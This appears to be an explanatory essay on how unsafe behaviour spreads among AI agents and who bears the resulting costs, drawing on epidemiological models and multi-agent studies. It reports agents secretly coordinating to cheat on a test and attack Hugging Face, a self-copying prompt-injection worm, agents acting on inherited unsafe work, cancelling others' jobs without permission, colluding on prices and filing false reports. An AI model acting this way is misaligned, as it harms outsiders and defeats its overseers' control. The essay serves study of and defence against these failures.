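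## Does unsafe behaviour spread between AI agents as infection spreads between people?

An infected person can harm strangers he never meets, because the people he infects can infect others. If one AI agent's unsafe behaviour led other agents to misbehave, and those agents led still others, a careless deployer could harm people far beyond its own customers, and much of the economics of infection would apply. If unsafe behaviour doesn't spread this way, a badly run agent is more like the noisy factory, which harms its neighbours but doesn't make other factories noisy.

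An incident in July 2026 looked much like an outbreak. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, on a difficult cybersecurity test. One created a secret message board, and others found it and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat, and that 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

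Seven hundred agents can do the same thing without having influenced each other, just as people on a beach can all get sunburnt without infecting each other. The messages make some influence very likely, but the agents also faced similar tasks and may have reached some of the same ideas separately. How they came to gather on one board is also uncertain. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists shared instructions, independent discovery and an unnoticed link between the agents as possible explanations. To separate contagion from a common cause, researchers need to know what each agent read and whether it would have behaved differently without reading it.

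### A reproduction number for agents

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, give a simple version of the reproduction number for agents:

R = k × p

Here k is the number of other agents that read what a misbehaving agent writes, and p is the chance that each reader adopts the behaviour and passes it on. As with a disease, an outbreak can grow only if R is above 1.

Wang and Saxena estimate p from tests of how often models follow malicious instructions planted in material they read. In one such test, the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed them 10.7 percent of the time. A model can follow an instruction without passing it on, so the true p is probably lower. Newer models may also be more resistant.

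In a team of four agents that read all of each other's messages, k is 3 and R is 3 × 0.107, or about 0.32. One misbehaving agent then leads, directly or indirectly, to an average of less than 0.5 further cases. On a forum where 1,000 agents read every post, k is 999 and R is about 107. The model is the same in both cases. On the forum, p would have to fall below about 0.1 percent to bring R below 1.

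An R slightly above 1 makes an outbreak possible but not likely. Let q be the chance that a chain started by one agent eventually dies out. Each reader either ignores the behaviour, with probability 1 − p, or adopts it and starts a chain that itself dies out, with probability p × q. All k readers have to do one or the other, so

q = (1 − p + pq)^k

If p is 10.7 percent, the chance of an outbreak, 1 − q, is 14 percent when ten agents read each message and 85 percent when twenty do. For a model that obeys 29.6 percent of the time, the chance is 97 percent with only ten readers per message. These figures describe only the early spread, when nearly every reader is seeing the behaviour for the first time. A real forum soon runs out of such readers.

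The formula treats every exposure as a separate draw with the same odds, roughly as standard disease models do. Agents may not behave like that. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told language models that some number of their ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely they were to accept it too. Acceptance stayed low until enough peers agreed, then rose steeply. Agents were as likely as not to accept a plausible claim once three expert peers had accepted it, but it took more than nine if the peers were unreliable. Instructions also made a large difference, as agents told to be trusting and sociable accepted a claim after one endorsement, while those told to be sceptical never did.

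A safety test that uses one misbehaving agent can miss behaviour that spreads only from several. Suppose an agent never copies one misbehaving peer but has a 50 percent chance of copying three. A tester who plants one bad agent on a forum of 1,000 will measure an R of zero, even though three would lead about half the forum to misbehave.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also simulated 30 agents on a network. Claims spread further when an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours, reaching 67 percent of agents on average compared with 43 percent on a more random network. This clustering tends to slow an ordinary infection instead, because an infected person's friends have mostly been exposed already. Once the agents agreed on a claim, they kept believing it even after the researchers removed the permanent believers that had established it. However, the models were small, and accepting a weather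 forecast is very different from taking part in a hack.

### Inheriting another agent's unsafe work

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent tested something closer to unsafe action. Their September 2026 study starts from the idea that an agent may rarely think of a prohibited shortcut itself but readily follow one that another agent has begun.

They built 20 scenarios, in areas such as finance, medical communication and software releases. In each, the agent could take a harmful action or a safe alternative. The agent received a normal task, a direct request to take the harmful action, or an instruction to continue another agent's work, with a record showing that the work was already heading towards the harmful action. A protected log recorded what the agent did, so harmful talk without harmful action did not count.

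| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The agents did harm in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 percent of tasks where they inherited unsafe work. The 95 percent figure comes from the Qwen model, which had weakened safeguards and had also written the unsafe records. That probably explains why it obeyed most direct requests as well. Without Qwen, the range is 40 to 85 percent.

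GLM-5.3 refused or failed to carry out four in five direct harmful requests, but went along with more than half when the same goal was presented as work in progress. A developer who tests a model only with direct requests would therefore overestimate how well it resists another agent's harmful influence.

The researchers also tested what happened when they cut the inherited record short. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in 6 of the 22 cases where the shortened record still contained a complete action, and in none of the 38 where it broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. This suggests that an agent taking over a task should check whether it has permission for each action, whatever the previous agent decided. Wu and colleagues recommend such checks but did not test them.

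The researchers wrote the unsafe work into the agent's history themselves and followed it for only one handover, so they did not observe a recipient passing the behaviour to a third agent, as would happen in an outbreak. Each model attempted each scenario once per condition. A model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true harm rate of almost 14 percent, by the usual statistical bound, so the experiment can't show how often the first misstep happens in practice.

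The results allow a rough calculation. In Wu and colleagues' version of R, k is the number of handovers an agent makes before someone corrects, isolates or resets it. If each agent hands its work to a single successor, R cannot exceed 1, however likely the successor is to act on unsafe work. With p at 55 percent, two successors bring R to 1.1. With p at 40 percent, it takes three to bring R above 1. These values of p assume that every agent that acts on the unsafe work also passes it on, which the experiment did not test.

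Deployers may not know their own k, and one who believes it is zero has no reason to worry about p. Wu and colleagues examined 14 cases of publicly available software for testing agents, looking for ways that supposedly separate runs could affect each other. In one popular tool's default setup, two runs shared a network, and the researchers passed data from one to the other. A second tool gave each run its own network, and the same attempt failed. These tests show that a path existed, but not that an agent would find it.

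### What the AgentWorm projection assumes

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the largest reproduction numbers for agents. They tested a worm, an attack that copies itself from one victim to the next, on an isolated network running OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program. The attack succeeded 40 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the model behind the agent. They then projected what might happen among 40,000 agents.

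The projection uses the SIS model, so an agent that someone cleans can catch the worm again. Each infected agent meets five others per cycle, and people clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle. Zhang and colleagues convert these figures into continuous rates:

R = ln(1 + 5 × success rate) ÷ −ln(1 − share cleaned)

At a success rate of 40 percent, the numerator is ln(3), or 1.10, and the denominator is 0.051, so R is 21. At 84 percent, R is 32. Changing only the share cleaned gives very different results.

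| Cleaned per cycle | R at 40% success | R at 84% success | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21 | 32 | 95–97% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 37–58% |
| 81% | 0.7 | just under 1 | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues chose the 5 percent to represent occasional manual oversight but did not measure it. They also don't say how long a cycle lasts in real time, so nobody can compare the figure with how quickly real operators notice a problem. The five contacts are an assumption too. If each agent met only one other per cycle, then at the average success rate of 63 percent and with half of infected agents cleaned, R would be 0.7 and the worm would die out.

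R also depends on the conversion formula. An agent that infects two others per cycle and stays infected for 20 cycles infects 40 in total, if enough vulnerable agents remain. This simpler count gives an R of 40 to 84 with 5 percent cleaned and 4 to 8.4 with half cleaned. The continuous version gives lower values because newly infected agents start infecting others within the same cycle, so it attributes some of the spread to them. Both methods are defensible, so a claim that agent worms have an R of 30 means little unless the method is given.

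The projection leaves out anything that would slow the worm over time. It assumes that every agent in a given curve runs the same model with the same weakness, that cleaned agents are as vulnerable as before, and that nobody fixes the software. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower, since people may notice odd requests, other messages compete for an agent's attention, and some operators change the default settings. They also found that running an agent's tools in an isolated environment stopped the attack completely in their tests, which brings R to zero however many other agents each one meets.

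### Vaccines and cures for agents

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigne-Lefebvre, 2025) tracked malicious instructions as they spread from agent to agent, and found that some defences reduce the spread. One defence it describes works rather like vaccination, giving agents false memories of having safely handled malicious instructions.

Suppose false memories cut p by 60 percent. In a group with an R of 2, R would drop to 0.8, and an outbreak would no longer grow. On the 1,000-agent forum, R would fall from 107 to about 43, and an outbreak would still spread rapidly. A vaccine that protects a small team may therefore make no noticeable difference on a large forum, where it is better to limit how many agents each message can reach.

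A vaccinated agent might also become suspicious of ordinary requests from the agents it works with. Peigne-Lefebvre reports a potential trade-off between security and efficient collaboration. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) treats trade-offs between security and usefulness as fundamental to systems of interacting agents.

False memories protect both the agent that has them and other agents, because an agent that refuses an instruction doesn't pass it on. A limit on outgoing messages mainly protects other agents, which affects who will want to pay for it.

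Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cowpox*, tested a contagious cure. They simulated 128 agents that chat in random pairs and can pick up a harmful image from each other. Without a defence, at least 94 percent were misbehaving after 50 rounds of chat. The researchers then put a detector in four of the agents, about 3 percent. When one of the four received the harmful image, it produced a harmless replacement, which other agents stored and passed on in the same way.

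After 50 rounds with the cure, no more than about 3 percent of agents were still misbehaving. But at the peak, between 55 and 78 percent were misbehaving at once, and by round 32 between 84 and 92 percent had been infected at some time. The cure can only start to spread after the harmful image reaches one of the four defenders, and by then the image has usually reached many other agents. With 16 defenders, the peak fell to around 40 percent.

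Four agents cured the other 124, whose owners did nothing. This is a large positive externality, proportionally larger than an ordinary vaccine's, because a vaccinated person blocks a disease but does not usually vaccinate her friends. The benefit depends on agents accepting material from strangers, which is also how the harmful image spread. The simulation covered only one kind of agent system, and every agent in it ran the same model. When the researchers let an attacker study the cure and respond, a second, smaller outbreak followed.

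### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

People vary in their immune systems and habits, so a disease that infects one person often doesn't infect another. But thousands of agents can run copies of the same model. Suppose one harmful message in ten sways the model. If each agent's response were independent, a message shown to 1,000 agents would sway about 100 of them. If the agents were identical copies with identical instructions, one message in ten would sway all 1,000 and the rest would sway none. The average is the same in both cases, but with identical agents, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually find a message that sways them all.

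Real agents lie somewhere between these extremes, since they have different instructions and memories but many share a model. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published designs for agents that trade shares and found that 12 run on OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Using different companies' models may help less than hoped. Wang and Saxena cite research on more than 350 language models which found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

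They also simulated a stock market in which agents read a fake headline. With 200 agents all trading as a DeepSeek model would, the market crashed in 93 percent of runs. Mixing models from three companies lowered the crash rate only to 92 percent, because all three sold everything on the fake news. Giving the DeepSeek agents five different investing styles lowered it to 4 percent, but with 400 agents every run still ended in a crash.

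This resembles a contaminated well more than a contagious disease. The headline reaches everyone at once, no agent needs to infect another, and R says nothing about how bad the result will be. Agents can also pass harm along while behaving quite sensibly. If one agent's sales push down a price, another may sell because the price has fallen. There is nothing wrong with the second agent to detect or cure, so Wang and Saxena argue for controls on the market itself, such as automatic trading halts. (Damage to things that agents share can arise without any contagion at all.)

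Sharing a model also has an advantage. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can update every copy at once, which lowers p everywhere, whereas a vaccination campaign has to reach people one at a time. Deployers can also act quickly. In the Tencent account, the unsafe behaviour is in an agent's working context and not in the underlying model, so a deployer can remove it by resetting the agent.

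A developer can release a patch to everyone overnight, but so far no patch gives complete protection. Downloaded copies keep the old weakness until their owners replace them. The weakness is also harder to remove than an ordinary security hole, since agents are useful precisely because they follow instructions they read. Wang and Saxena cite work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

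A person who recovers from measles is protected for life, but resetting an agent leaves it as vulnerable as before. In the Cowpox simulation, agents lost their protection when they deleted the cure from memory. The SIS model is therefore the better starting point for agents. The immunity argument against caution also fails, because letting more agents go wrong would not build herd immunity.

One agent's failure can still protect others in a way that has no close parallel in disease. Wu and colleagues at Tencent suggest training models on records of real failures, so that they learn to reject unsafe work from other agents and correct their own. If that works, and whoever saw the failure reports it to the developer, a single recorded case could help protect every copy of a model, including those that never encountered the problem.

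## Do agents serving separate users damage what they share?

Agents can also damage a shared resource without copying each other's behaviour. Suppose ten researchers each have an agent, and all ten agents draw on one computing budget. If every agent starts its jobs at the same time, the money may run out before any important job finishes.

This may be a coordination failure rather than an externality, even though each agent uses up money that other researchers need. A coordination failure is a bad result that the parties could avoid by following a common plan that none of them would gain by breaking. For problems like choosing which side of the road to drive on, publishing the rule is usually enough. Few drivers need the threat of a fine to follow it, since nobody wants to meet oncoming traffic. Taxes and penalties suit problems like speeding, where a driver in a hurry gains by breaking the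 limit and puts other people at risk.

### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements in 77 simulated scenarios. In one, a single agent, the coordinator, served all the users. In the other, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. Each user had their own goal, and the shared resource was never enough to satisfy everyone.

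In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. In one, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. In the software scenarios, four programmers wanted to add their fixes to a shared codebase before a deadline, but there was too little capacity to test all the fixes. In the clinic scenarios, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, so seeing one meant moving someone else's routine appointment. In the remaining scenarios, agents arranged a group food order, restaurant reservation or trip.

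| Scenarios | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software fixes | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software fixes | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | GPT-5.6-sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
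| Clinic, all facts in one call | GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% |

The computing and software rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The clinic rows show the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing theirs.

Separate agents also did worse at group bookings. In each of those scenarios, one user had a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

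Messaging helped a great deal with the computing budget, where agents without it achieved only 7 percent (Opus 5) and 2 percent (Sonnet 5) of the best result. But it could do harm in the clinic, where Opus 5's agents succeeded 81 percent of the time without direct messages and 69.5 percent with them, though they could read shared patient notes in both cases.

### Too timid, too forceful or too hasty

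With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. Lower scores in large teams went along with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. Selfishness can't explain the inaction, because an agent that never acts gets nothing done for its own user.

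Other agents were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. A Claude model judged whether the agents had permission, and nobody checked its judgments against a human's. These takeovers are an externality because the researcher who loses a job has no say in the decision. But runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, perhaps because more important jobs replaced the cancelled ones. A charge for cancelling someone's job might therefore protect individual researchers while reducing the total value of the work.

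In the clinic, when Opus 5's agents failed to get an urgent patient seen in time, they had often booked a later day instead of moving someone's routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents tended instead to offer a place on a waiting list, advice on self-care or a referral to the emergency department. Opus 5's agents would have served their own patients better by giving other patients less weight. An externality leads people to give others too little weight, but these agents arguably gave the patients with routine appointments too much.

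The group bookings went wrong mostly because agents ordered too soon. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in at least 94 percent of completed runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model. Agents honoured the request 56 to 68 percent of the time when they had it in view and 19 to 36 percent when they did not.

### Remedies without penalties

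Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, none of which involved a charge or penalty. In the clinic, they gave every agent three instructions: offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and finish the booking before ending the call. Success across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5 to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5. Clear instructions therefore prevented most of the failures. The coordinators had scored 84.3 and 74.2 percent without these instructions, so the results don't show that separate agents are better than one.

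In the computing-budget scenario, the researchers added a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Claude teams of every size did better with a lead. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the software scenarios, Opus 5's agents needed no lead once they knew the release manager's order of priority.

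Having a lead made almost no difference to group bookings. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. Of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed, 73 percent succeeded with the block, compared with 45.5 percent when rerun without it.

Charging per token could also have kept unimportant jobs out of the computing budget, if each agent knew what its user's jobs were worth. But it would not have made an agent read its messages or find an urgent patient a same-day appointment. Most of these failures are better fixed by changing procedures than by charging for use.

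Prices may still have one advantage over a lead that ranks jobs by importance. The lead depends on users to describe their jobs honestly, and a researcher who calls every job critical might get more of the budget. She has less reason to exaggerate if she has to pay for her tokens. The experiments did not test this, because the scenarios fixed what each user said. The experiments also relied on someone who could give every agent the same instructions, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that shared workspaces often have no such person.

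### How much of the loss comes from self-interest?

An experiment with two simulated servers gives a rough answer. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish before a deadline. Server A could complete six jobs per round, and server B could complete two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but the status report still listed it as unavailable.

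In the main test, nine jobs remained with one round to go. Every agent saw a record showing that server A was working again, but the agents could not communicate. All nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose server A, which completed six jobs while server B stood idle. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did the same. If seven agents had chosen A and two had chosen B, the servers would have completed eight jobs.

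Crowding onto server A was against an agent's own interest. If eight others choose A, the ninth has a six in nine chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. The better plan, with seven agents at A and two at B, would hold without penalties because an agent at A has a six in seven chance of success, and switching to B would lower that to two in three.

| How the nine agents choose | Jobs completed, on average |
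|---|---|
| All choose A | 6.00 |
| Each chooses A with 81% probability, the self-interested balance | 7.29 |
| Each chooses A with 74% probability, the best common rate | 7.40 |
| Someone assigns seven to A and two to B | 8.00 |

Self-interested agents choose server A slightly too often because they ignore how they crowd each other out. This externality accounts for the difference between 7.29 jobs at the self-interested balance and 7.40 at the best common rate, so a perfectly set charge for using A would gain only 0.11 jobs. Moving from unanimous choice to the self-interested balance would gain 1.29, and assigning the servers would gain 0.60 beyond the best common rate. The agents didn't know that nine jobs remained, which might excuse some of the crowding, but Haiku's choices stayed the same when the researchers gave it that number.

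The agents crowded together partly because they ran the same model on the same information, so Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without explaining what it was for.

| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Different numbers helped these two models spread out, although their overall preference for server A was almost the same as when the whole group shared a number. Haiku still sent every job to A. It spread out only with an explicit rule that agents with numbers below 0.22 choose B and the rest choose A, which raised its average to 7.46. Crowding does no harm when there is enough capacity or time. The agents lost nothing by all choosing A when only six jobs were left or when they had a second round to finish in.

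A different externality arises before anyone knows that server A is working. An agent that tries it risks wasting a turn, but everyone benefits if it finds the server working, so each agent has a reason to let another go first. Here too, much of the improvement came from giving agents information. In one version of the test, a 69-word description of how server A might recover cut missed deadlines from 60.9 to 6.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

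### Running down a shared reserve

Self-interest could matter more when agents use a resource repeatedly, because what one agent takes now is unavailable to the others later. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this with four agents that each managed a household's electricity. The households drew on a shared reserve that refilled fastest when half full. Together they needed 11 kilowatt-hours more per round than they could supply themselves.

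The agents kept the reserve healthy when it could refill by at least that much. When it could refill by at most 9.17 kilowatt-hours, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs, and the same agents bore most of the resulting shortages in later rounds.

The researchers also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. If these users valued each round 5 percent less than the one before, they would preserve the reserve. At 10 percent, they would drain it, although an equally impatient planner would not. The language models' results were close to those of the more impatient users. Self-interest therefore causes damage only when users are also short-sighted. The experiment can't show whether the agents planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled or failed to coordinate.

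A charge on withdrawals might help even short-sighted agents, because they would pay immediately for later damage. Better planning might be enough for some of them. With more reasoning effort, Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level dropped from 46 to 10 percent, but GPT and Grok did not improve.

### When safety is nobody's job

Agents can also fail to protect people when they all work for one owner towards the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a program built by a manager agent and eight coding agents with one built by a single agent. Both programs were meant to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

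The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

With some models, teams caught a much smaller share of cases than single agents did. The share was 59 percentage points lower for Claude Mythos Preview and 36 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point lower for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from the same team's results on another task.

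Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss dangerously ill patients, and to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap, but less of the gap on the news task. This statistical link doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gaps.

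Having agents talk in group chats or review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to give the team a written safety specification. A deployer can do this without anyone else's agreement, so regulation isn't needed to make it possible. But the deployer may not have enough reason to do it, since the patients bear the risk.

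### A rule that costs the agents money

In the clinic, the instructions helped agents do what their users already wanted. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests rules in a harder case, where breaking them is profitable. It put two agents in charge of competing firms and told them to make as much profit as possible. Each firm chose how much of two products to make. If each specialised in one product, both could charge more, at the expense of buyers who had no part in the decision.

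The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules.

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 79,829 |
| Written ban on collusion | 44.4% | 76,711 |
| Automatic monitoring and penalties | 5.6% | 66,815 |

The written ban specifically prohibited dividing the market and warned the firms that their decisions might be monitored, but it had no reliable effect. GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. Under the enforced rules, a program checked each round for signs of collusion. It could first warn a firm, then fine it 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspend it. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

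The paper gives a simple condition for deterrence:

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here p is the chance that the program detects collusion and acts, and S is the expected penalty if it does. If colluding earns a firm an extra $300 and the program catches it one time in four, the penalty has to be at least $1,200 to cancel the gain. If a written ban carries no penalty, S is zero, so a firm interested only in profit has no reason to obey it.

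The comparison probably overstates what the fines alone achieved. Firms under the enforced rules also received regular notices of where they stood and how to comply, which may have helped. The program penalised the same patterns the researchers used to measure collusion, so it could have missed other ways of keeping prices high. Profits did fall, but partly because of the fines.

Written rules are sometimes enough even when agents have a reason to break them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) found that written instructions and a technical block each reduced completed violations to zero in a different simulation. A reasonable first step would be to try a written rule and measure whether agents follow it, particularly where a violation does little harm.

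Removing the profit from collusion may not end it once it has started. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents continued to collude after the reward stopped, even when they knew this. Replacing one of two colluding agents did not stop the other from colluding, but wiping the agents' memories ended the collusion. A regulator might therefore need to order a memory wipe as well as a fine.

### Who can enforce the rules?

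Agents may not adopt good rules by themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a simulated fishery wrote rules that would have saved the group, then voted them down. One organisation's restraint can't be relied on either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which hold back from a shared resource quickly lose out to others that don't. It points to monitoring, enforceable quotas and gradually increasing penalties as ways to sustain such a resource.

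A laboratory can ration its own computing budget, and a clinic can set rules for every agent that uses its calendar, so the enforcer need not be a government. Both institutions have a reason to act, because waste and missed appointments harm the people they serve. The case for outside regulation is stronger when agents or their users profit from harming people who have no say in the rules. In the simulated market, an agreement between the two firms would not have protected buyers, because both firms gained from high prices.

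Agents can use rule enforcement to harm their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let competing agents report each other for breaking rules, and removed any agent that was reported. Half the agents ran a model that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. These agents filed false reports against rivals, although their training did not cover reporting. In two of the three simulated settings, honest agents were removed almost as fast as dishonest ones.

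A better system took account of each agent's record and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. Every agent started with a reliability score of 2/3. Its score after v accurate reports was

(2 + v) ÷ (3 + v + penalty points)

If an agent's first false report adds three penalty points, its score falls from 67 to 33 percent, and if the second adds six, the score falls to 17 percent. An accurate report after that raises it only to 23 percent, so an agent can't easily make up for false accusations with a few true ones. Low-scoring agents had less power to trigger an investigation. This system ranked first or second in 11 of 12 tests, but it relied on a separate model, run by the platform, to check whether accusations were true.

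## Who bears the risk that an AI agent creates, and who has reason to reduce it?

In the simulated market, fines changed what the agents did because the researchers had told them to make a profit. A real agent has no money of its own, so a fine or a lost sale falls on a person or company behind it. How careful the agent is depends on how much that person or company stands to lose, and on what its developer trained it to do.

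Healthy people have a selfish reason to be careful during an epidemic, because they could fall ill. An agent that reads a malicious message and starts leaking data is not harmed in this way. Its deployer can reset it, and other copies of the same model keep running as before.

### What each party loses

Suppose a hotel group's website uses a booking agent that runs on an AI laboratory's model. The agent reads a malicious message, leaks guests' card details and passes the message on to agents at several travel firms. The breach does $1 million of harm.

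| Who | Loss |
|---|---|
| Guests (users) | $100,000 |
| Hotel group (deployer) | $300,000 |
| Laboratory (developer) | $20,000 |
| Travel firms and their customers (outsiders) | $580,000 |

The guests lose money but can do little to make the agent safer. The laboratory could train its model to resist such messages. If the training costs $50,000 and the breach is otherwise certain, the laboratory has no reason to pay for it alone, since it would save only $20,000. But the hotel group would gladly pay for the training, and it already has a contract with the laboratory. Bargaining of the kind Coase described can work quite well between a deployer and a developer.

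If the training cost $500,000, it would still save twice that amount, but the guests, the hotel group and the laboratory together lose only $420,000 from the breach. The travel firms would have to contribute, and before the breach they don't know that they need to.

The hotel group is itself harmed by this breach, so it resembles a healthy person during an epidemic, who takes some care but less than society would like. Other harms come from an agent that pursues its task too aggressively. If the hotel group tells an agent to win more bookings, and the agent floods a rival's website with fake reservations, the hotel group loses nothing and may even gain. It is then more like an infected person who goes out as usual. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was this kind of harm, and it hit a company that had no part in the test the agents were taking.

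### When a partner's carelessness makes protection less worthwhile

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing it started in Malta, and nobody inspected it at Frankfurt or London. An airline that carefully screened its own passengers' bags could still have lost a plane this way. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) uses airline baggage to study situations in which one party's lack of protection raises the risk to others, whatever those others do.

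Two companies whose agents work together can face the same problem. Suppose a breach costs a company 1,000. Without protection, the company has a 20 percent chance of a direct breach. If its partner is unprotected, it also has a 10 percent chance of a breach through the partner, which its own protection can't prevent. The table gives a company's average cost, including the price of protection.

| The company's choice | Partner protects | Partner does not |
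|---|---|---|
| Protect, at a price of 185 | 185 | 285 |
| Protect, at a price of 220 | 220 | 320 |
| Do not protect | 200 | 280 |

If neither company protects itself, each one's expected cost is 280 rather than 300, because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a company can lose the 1,000 only once. The direct risk accounts for 200. The 10 percent risk from the partner adds 80, because it matters only in the 80 percent of cases without a direct breach.

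When protection costs 185, a company gains by buying it only if its partner does too. Protection saves the company 200 on average if its partner is also protected, but only 180 if its partner is careless, because the company may then lose the 1,000 anyway. Both companies buying protection and neither buying it are therefore stable outcomes, since neither company gains by changing its choice alone. When neither is protected, each bears an average cost 95 higher than if both were.

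When protection costs 220, each company finds it cheaper on average to go without, whatever its partner does. As a result, neither protects itself, and each loses an average of 280. If both protected themselves, each would lose only 220.

If protection costs 185, a promise might be enough to solve the problem, since each company wants to protect itself once it trusts the other to do the same. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could help by letting its members refuse to do business with unprotected companies. If protection costs 220, a company that fully trusts its partner still saves 20 by breaking its own promise, so the payoffs have to change. By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a fine just above 40 for going unprotected would be enough. If protection costs 185, a fine just above 5 would be enough.

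The problem is worse in a network because a computer virus can infect every machine it reaches, whereas a bomb explodes only once. If ten unprotected companies are connected in this way, each has a 61 percent chance of a breach from the other nine. Blocking direct breaches then saves any one company only about 77 on average, less than the 220 that protection costs, even though each company loses an average of 690 when none are protected.

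Vaccination has the opposite pattern, since a vaccine is worth more to a person when fewer others have had it. Some defences for agents are similar. For example, an agent that ignores malicious instructions from anyone is worth more to its owner when the owner's partners are more careless. But checking the software on a company's own computers doesn't protect it from a malicious message sent by a partner's trusted agent. Fear can therefore make deployers more cautious, much as it does people in an epidemic, but only if they have defences that work against their partners' mistakes.

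In Kunreuther and Heal's game, two companies are completely safe if both are protected, but protected AI agents may still be at risk. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system when they interact, so securing each one separately is not enough. They mostly anticipate threats that are not yet common, and they do not show how large the remaining risk would be.

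### How many agents would a company use?

Companies also choose how widely to use agents, and wider use gives a breach more to damage. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that chooses its level of deployment, α, and its security spending, d, to make as much profit as possible:

profit = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the company is to use it, and λ is how costly a breach is. The first two terms are the benefit of deployment, which tails off because larger numbers of agents are harder to manage. The third is the expected loss from breaches, which is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. Damage increases with capability because Choi assumes that companies give more capable agents more access and authority.

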